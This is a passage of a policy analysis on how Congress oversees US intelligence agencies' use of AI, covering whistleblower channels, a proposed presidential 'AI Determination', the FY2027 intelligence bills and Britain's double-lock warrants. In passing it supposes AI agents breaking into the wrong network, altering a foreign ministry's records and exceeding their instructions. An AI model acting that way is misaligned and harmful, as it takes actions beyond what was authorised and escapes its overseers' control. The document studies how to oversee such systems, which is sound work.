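The GAO's access depends largely on which institution runs the AI. Its auditors could count the unfinished parts of the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. But a 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence lets agencies generally withhold information about "core" intelligence work, including collection operations and analysis. The GAO also can't sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. The Senate committee still finds the GAO useful for administrative questions, and the committee's 2026 report asks it to audit how intelligence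 agencies help vet Chinese students' visa applications.

### What can a whistleblower do?

An engineer who sees an agency's AI agents break into the wrong network can't tell a newspaper without risking prosecution. A 1998 law instead lets an employee or contractor take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. Urgent concerns include serious violations of law and false statements to Congress, but not disagreements about policy.

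If the inspector general does not forward the complaint, the employee can go to the committees directly, but must first tell the inspector general and get the agency head's directions on how to do so securely. An agency head could therefore delay a complaint about their own conduct by not giving those directions.

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, still had not reached Congress about eight months after an intelligence official filed it. Officials had been arguing about how to share such highly classified material. Gabbard's office called the complaint baseless. The inspector general showed it to congressional leaders in February.

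The Senate's 2027 bill would require inspectors general to give a whistleblower security guidance within seven days. Wyden welcomed this, but noted that agency directors could still see complaints from people who feared retaliation. He proposed restoring other whistleblower protections that the committee had put in earlier bills, some of them for five years. All nine Republicans voted against his amendment, which lost by one vote.

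Existing law forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, but intelligence employees mostly have to seek a remedy inside the executive branch rather than in court. With AI, a person may also see something alarming without knowing what the president authorized. An engineer who sees altered purchase records, for example, might be looking at a crime or a lawful covert action.

### A director with two jobs

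Gabbard announced in August 2025 that she would cut the staff of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence by more than 40 percent. Jay Clayton is the office's second confirmed director in less than 18 months. His earlier government posts were federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

On October 4 Trump put Clayton in charge of the "Super Intelligence Force", a White House group meant to keep the United States ahead in AI and coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies (NPR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews so far, and that the group was focusing on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

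Combining the jobs makes it easier for Congress to question the official who leads on AI, because the Director of National Intelligence regularly appears before the intelligence committees, while White House advisers often refuse to testify. But the director also oversees much of the reporting on the agencies' AI. Clayton would have to tell Congress about the risks of a technology that the president has asked him to promote, and he would have a smaller office to do it with.

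### A presidential signature for high-risk AI

Readers can assess each proposed reform by asking whether it addresses a failure that has actually occurred, how an agency could comply on paper without changing much, and how much the reform would slow the agency down or reduce secrecy.

Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposed a law modeled on the covert-action statute. The law would cover AI that poses a significant risk of loss of life. It would also cover AI if the government could reasonably foresee that a leak about its existence or use would seriously damage diplomatic or military relations. Examples include AI that could start an armed conflict or use force on its own, and AI that leads directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people.

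Before an agency used such a tool, the president would have to sign an "AI Determination" that

1. briefly describes the tool;
2. determines that using it is necessary to promote national security;
3. names the agencies that may use it;
4. assesses that its use would not violate the Constitution or American law; and
5. concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Under Deeks's proposal, the president would have to notify certain committees of Congress shortly after signing, and keep them informed about significant failures and changes in how agencies use the tool. The proposal would not require notice before the tool is used, although the covert-action statute normally requires advance notice.

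The proposal would also ban high-risk AI that is likely to influence American politics or media, even if nobody intends it to. The existing covert-action ban depends on intent, so a deepfake video made for a foreign audience could be legal under it but illegal under the new ban if Americans were very likely to see the video.

This reform could make it harder for officials to avoid scrutiny by choosing a convenient label, since it could require the same determination whether the CIA, the NSA or Cyber Command used the agents. But Deeks would apply it only to uses that existing reporting laws don't cover. Lawyers could argue that this excludes Cyber Command's attack on the ministry, because the Pentagon already has to describe such operations in quarterly briefings. Congress would need to narrow that exception for the reform to work in this case.

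The trigger could also be hard to apply. Nearly any tool for spying on foreign governments might damage relations if it leaked, so the president could receive dozens of determinations or hardly any, depending on how cautious the lawyer is. Frontier models add a problem that was less obvious in 2023, because the same model can translate a letter or wipe a server. If officials treated the model as the "tool", a single determination might cover everything it does. An approval would restrain an agency more if it listed what the AI agents may do, such as copy files but not alter them.

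The main drawback is the demand on the president's time. As an alternative, Deeks would let Cabinet-level officials sign for their own agencies and report to the committees that oversee them. This would be faster, but a Secretary of Defense has less reason than a president to consult the State Department. Deeks also suggests that the military and the intelligence agencies might need separate statutes. If the statutes had different thresholds, officials would again have a reason to prefer one operator over the other.

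### The intelligence bills for 2027

Each year the two intelligence committees write a bill that authorizes spending and changes the agencies' rules. The Senate committee approved its 2027 version on May 20, 2026, by 14 votes to 3. The House committee approved a different version on July 20, according to a House Intelligence Committee press release (2026).

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. The 2026 version passed the House attached to the annual defense act (House Intelligence Committee, *Crawford Himes on House Passage of the FY26 Intelligence Authorization Act*, 2025), and the 2027 version could take the same route. By mid-October, the full House had passed this year's defense bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).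 Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the time new members take office on January 3 will expire.

The Senate version has 11 sections on AI. These five matter most for oversight, according to the text of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026):

| Section | Requirement | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 702 | A review of AI that helps to choose targets for lethal attacks, and a report on how autonomous the tools are and whether people must check their output | Only one report |
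| 703 | A review of AI agents' access to intelligence within a year, followed by guidance on using agents | The director must only consider many of the controls |
| 705 | Reports every 180 days on novel uses of AI that agencies are considering | Expires in October 2032 |
| 706 | Labels on AI output used in lethal targeting, which name the model and its task | Does not cover other operations |
| 707 | Research into how the agencies' AI could escalate a conflict by accident | Depends on funding |

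Section 705 comes closest to giving Congress advance notice. It would require reports on novel uses of AI. A use would count as novel if it is missing from an agency's inventory of AI uses, breaks a restriction in that inventory, or is "high-impact" under executive branch policy. An earlier intelligence act provides for guidance on these inventories, so they don't depend entirely on presidential memoranda. The reports would all be classified and would have to describe each use's purpose, risks, safeguards and testing, including any tests the agency has yet to do.

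This would help with late notice, but only if an agency plans slowly enough. If the director sends a report on January 1, the CIA could think of a new use for AI agents two weeks later, deploy it by April and add it to its inventory. By the time the next report is due at the end of June, the CIA would no longer be "considering" the use and the inventory would already list it, so the report could leave it out. The CIA wants to complete most technology purchases within six months, so this could happen fairly often. The section doesn't forbid an agency from deploying AI that it has not yet reported.

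An agency could also keep its reports short by writing broad inventory entries. If "AI support for network operations" is already on the list, lawyers could argue that using agents to alter a ministry's records is not a new use. Congress could fix both problems by requiring notice before any AI system gains a new power, such as changing files.

Section 703 would require the director to consider policies for logging agents' actions, reversing unauthorized ones, and tracing every action to a cleared person. That could make lost records less common. However, the logging provision covers what agents do to information "within the intelligence community", so it may not cover what they do to a foreign ministry's files. The section would also require a system for tracking incidents in which somebody compromises an agency's AI. That system might not cover an agent that attacks the wrong country without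 having been compromised.

One part of section 703 could cause real delays. Until the review of access systems is complete, the director could not let an "external department or agency" use intelligence agencies' information in AI agents. If Cyber Command counts as external, its AI agents might have to do without the NSA's intelligence for up to a year, while NSPM-11 directs agencies to share AI data.

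The House bill focuses more on adoption. It would "significantly" increase funding for frontier AI, though the public text doesn't give an amount. It would also establish in law a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community. The Biden administration had one, but Federal News Network found it unclear whether anyone does the job now. That uncertainty also affects the Senate bill, because section 703 assigns the officer several tasks. CyberScoop reported that the House bill would also write the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center into law and expand its role.

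The House bill would give the intelligence community's inspector general the same law enforcement powers as inspectors general in Cabinet departments. Christopher Fox, who holds the post, argued in a statement to a closed meeting that such powers could have exposed past abuses sooner and preserved evidence. The destroyed interrogation tapes support his point about evidence. But even with the power to seize a server, his office would still need someone who can read an AI agent's logs, and the new powers would not protect Fox from dismissal.

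The Senate bill would weaken one existing check by ending Senate confirmation for two top lawyers, the CIA's general counsel and the Director of National Intelligence's. Wyden called this especially troubling because these officials give legal advice on secret and potentially controversial activities. Judges rarely review such activities, and a confirmation hearing is one of the few chances senators have to question the CIA's top lawyer in public before that lawyer starts approving operations.

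### Putting parts of NSPM-11 into law

Nguyen proposes putting the memorandum's accountability rules into statute, which would prevent a president from revoking them on his own, as Trump did with Obama's order requiring drone casualty reports.

Whether the reforms would help depends largely on which parts Congress enacts. A law that made commanders responsible for AI, or banned surveillance that is already unlawful, would add little. Congress would gain more by requiring the yearly lists of high-impact uses and the written waivers that the Biden framework had called for.

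Agencies could still write vague lists or grant waivers routinely. Keeping the lists classified would limit the loss of secrecy, and agencies that manage AI properly need similar records anyway. The stronger objection is that statutes in this field quickly become outdated. A definition of "high-impact" written in 2023 might not have covered AI agents. Congress could put the duty to keep records into law and let agencies update the technical categories, provided they notify the committees whenever they narrow one.

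### Engineers for the committees, and notices for both sets

Technical staff with security clearances would address narrow notice and misleading briefings. An engineer could ask whether AI agents can edit files, who can stop them, and how often they have exceeded their instructions. Congress can't match AI companies' salaries, but it could borrow people from universities or government laboratories.

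In its 2026 report, the Senate committee argues for faster clearances or "one-time read-ins" for AI researchers and companies, so that agencies can warn them about foreign threats. A read-in gives someone access to a particular secret. Congress could seek the same access for independent researchers who would advise the committees about an agency's model.

An agency could technically comply by showing an engineer a summary but not the logs or the model. The president could also leave the engineer out of a restricted briefing. To prevent that exclusion, the law would need to let each committee leader bring at least one cleared expert to any briefing on AI. That would add four people to a Gang of Eight briefing if only the intelligence committees' leaders used the right. Each extra person adds some risk of a leak, but the increase would be small for a program that already employs contractors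 and company engineers.

Sharing notices between the defense and intelligence committees would more directly address the choice between military and intelligence labels. If the Secretary of Defense notified the defense committees of an AI cyber operation, the intelligence committees would receive the same notice. The defense committees would likewise receive the notices of covert action that go to the intelligence committees. If the most sensitive notices went only to the leaders of the two intelligence and four defense committees, 12 people would receive them.

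Space policy offers a small precedent. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the defense committees have endorsed giving intelligence overseers one-time access to selected Title 10 space programs. The committee values this but still worries about "siloes" between Title 10 and Title 50 special access programs, and it wants its annual space briefing to include all the relevant restricted information.

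Sending the same notice to the intelligence and armed services committees would make it harder for officials to describe an operation as military to one set of committees and as intelligence to the other. The notices could still be too vague to help, and each set might assume that the other was overseeing the operation. The armed services committees have also resisted sharing oversight before.

### Britain's judicial commissioners

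Britain uses judges from outside the agencies to approve some surveillance before it happens. Under the "double lock" in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a government minister first approves a warrant for intercepting messages or hacking a device. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must then approve it.

The commissioner considers whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate, using the principles that courts apply when they review government decisions. A commissioner who refuses a warrant must give written reasons, and the minister can appeal to the chief commissioner. In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant first, but a commissioner must review it within three working days. If the commissioner then refuses to approve it, the warrant ends, and the agency may have to destroy what it collected.

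An American version of the British system would be most useful for AI that picks surveillance targets. The surveillance court approves only the general rules under Section 702, whereas a commissioner could examine the targeting software and its error rates before an agency used it. The British commissioners also have a panel of technical advisers. The American court can already appoint technical experts, but it can ask them only about programs the government brings to it.

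The British system would provide less of a check on the attack on the ministry. Hacking warrants under the 2016 act are for obtaining information, so to alter the purchase records, British officials would probably rely on a 1994 law that lets a minister authorize acts abroad without a commissioner's prior approval. The commissioners' office can inspect these authorizations afterwards. Britain therefore leaves destructive operations overseas mainly to ministers, much as the United States leaves them to the president and the Secretary of Defense.

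Agencies could also weaken the double lock by seeking very broad warrants. British commissioners refuse few applications, which might mean that agencies prepare them carefully or that judges defer too readily. The urgent procedure could be a problem when agencies use AI, since AI agents can collect a great deal in the three working days allowed before a judge reviews the warrant. In ordinary cases, the judge's review adds some delay, but only a few more people learn the secret.

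### What the agencies would object to

Agencies would probably object first to the delay. Ratcliffe has said the CIA can't wait for a risk-free approach, and an operation may depend on a software flaw that the target could fix at any time. This is a good argument against requiring a new signature for every step, but a weaker one against approving the permitted actions in advance, since an agency planning to spend weeks inside a ministry's network usually has time to decide whether its AI agents may change anything there. The covert-action statute also lets a president decide quickly and put the finding in writing within 48 hours.

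Secrecy is a more serious concern for some reforms. A description of what an AI system can't do would be valuable to a foreign spy, and Congress has leaked before. But most of the proposals would send classified documents to people who already handle classified material. Agencies could also keep details about targets separate from the rules that govern the model, so an engineer could check the rules without learning a target's name.

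Presidents may object that Congress is interfering with their constitutional powers over foreign affairs and the armed forces. They have long claimed some right to delay notice of covert action. Congress can reply that it controls spending, a power it used when it banned funding for covert action that lacked a presidential finding. The president would have a stronger case against a law that let a committee or a judge veto a military operation than against one that required notice.

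Members of both parties also want notice when the other party holds the White House. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2026 report, Cotton and four other Republicans complain that during the war in Gaza, the Biden administration's Secretary of Defense told Congress about pauses in weapons shipments to Israel, but the Director of National Intelligence did not report any changes in intelligence support. The two officials were subject to different notification rules. The Senate bill would require the director to report such changes, and Democrats could use the same reasoning in January to argue for notice about AI.

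The most serious objection is that Congress already receives more reports than it can use. The Senate bill would itself repeal several reporting requirements that the committee considers outdated or duplicative. Section 705 would add a classified report every six months, and a few dozen staff, too few of them engineers, might learn little from it. Giving the committees direct access to AI agents' logs would require less writing from the agencies and let staff check what officials tell them. But Congress would first have to hire people who can read the logs.
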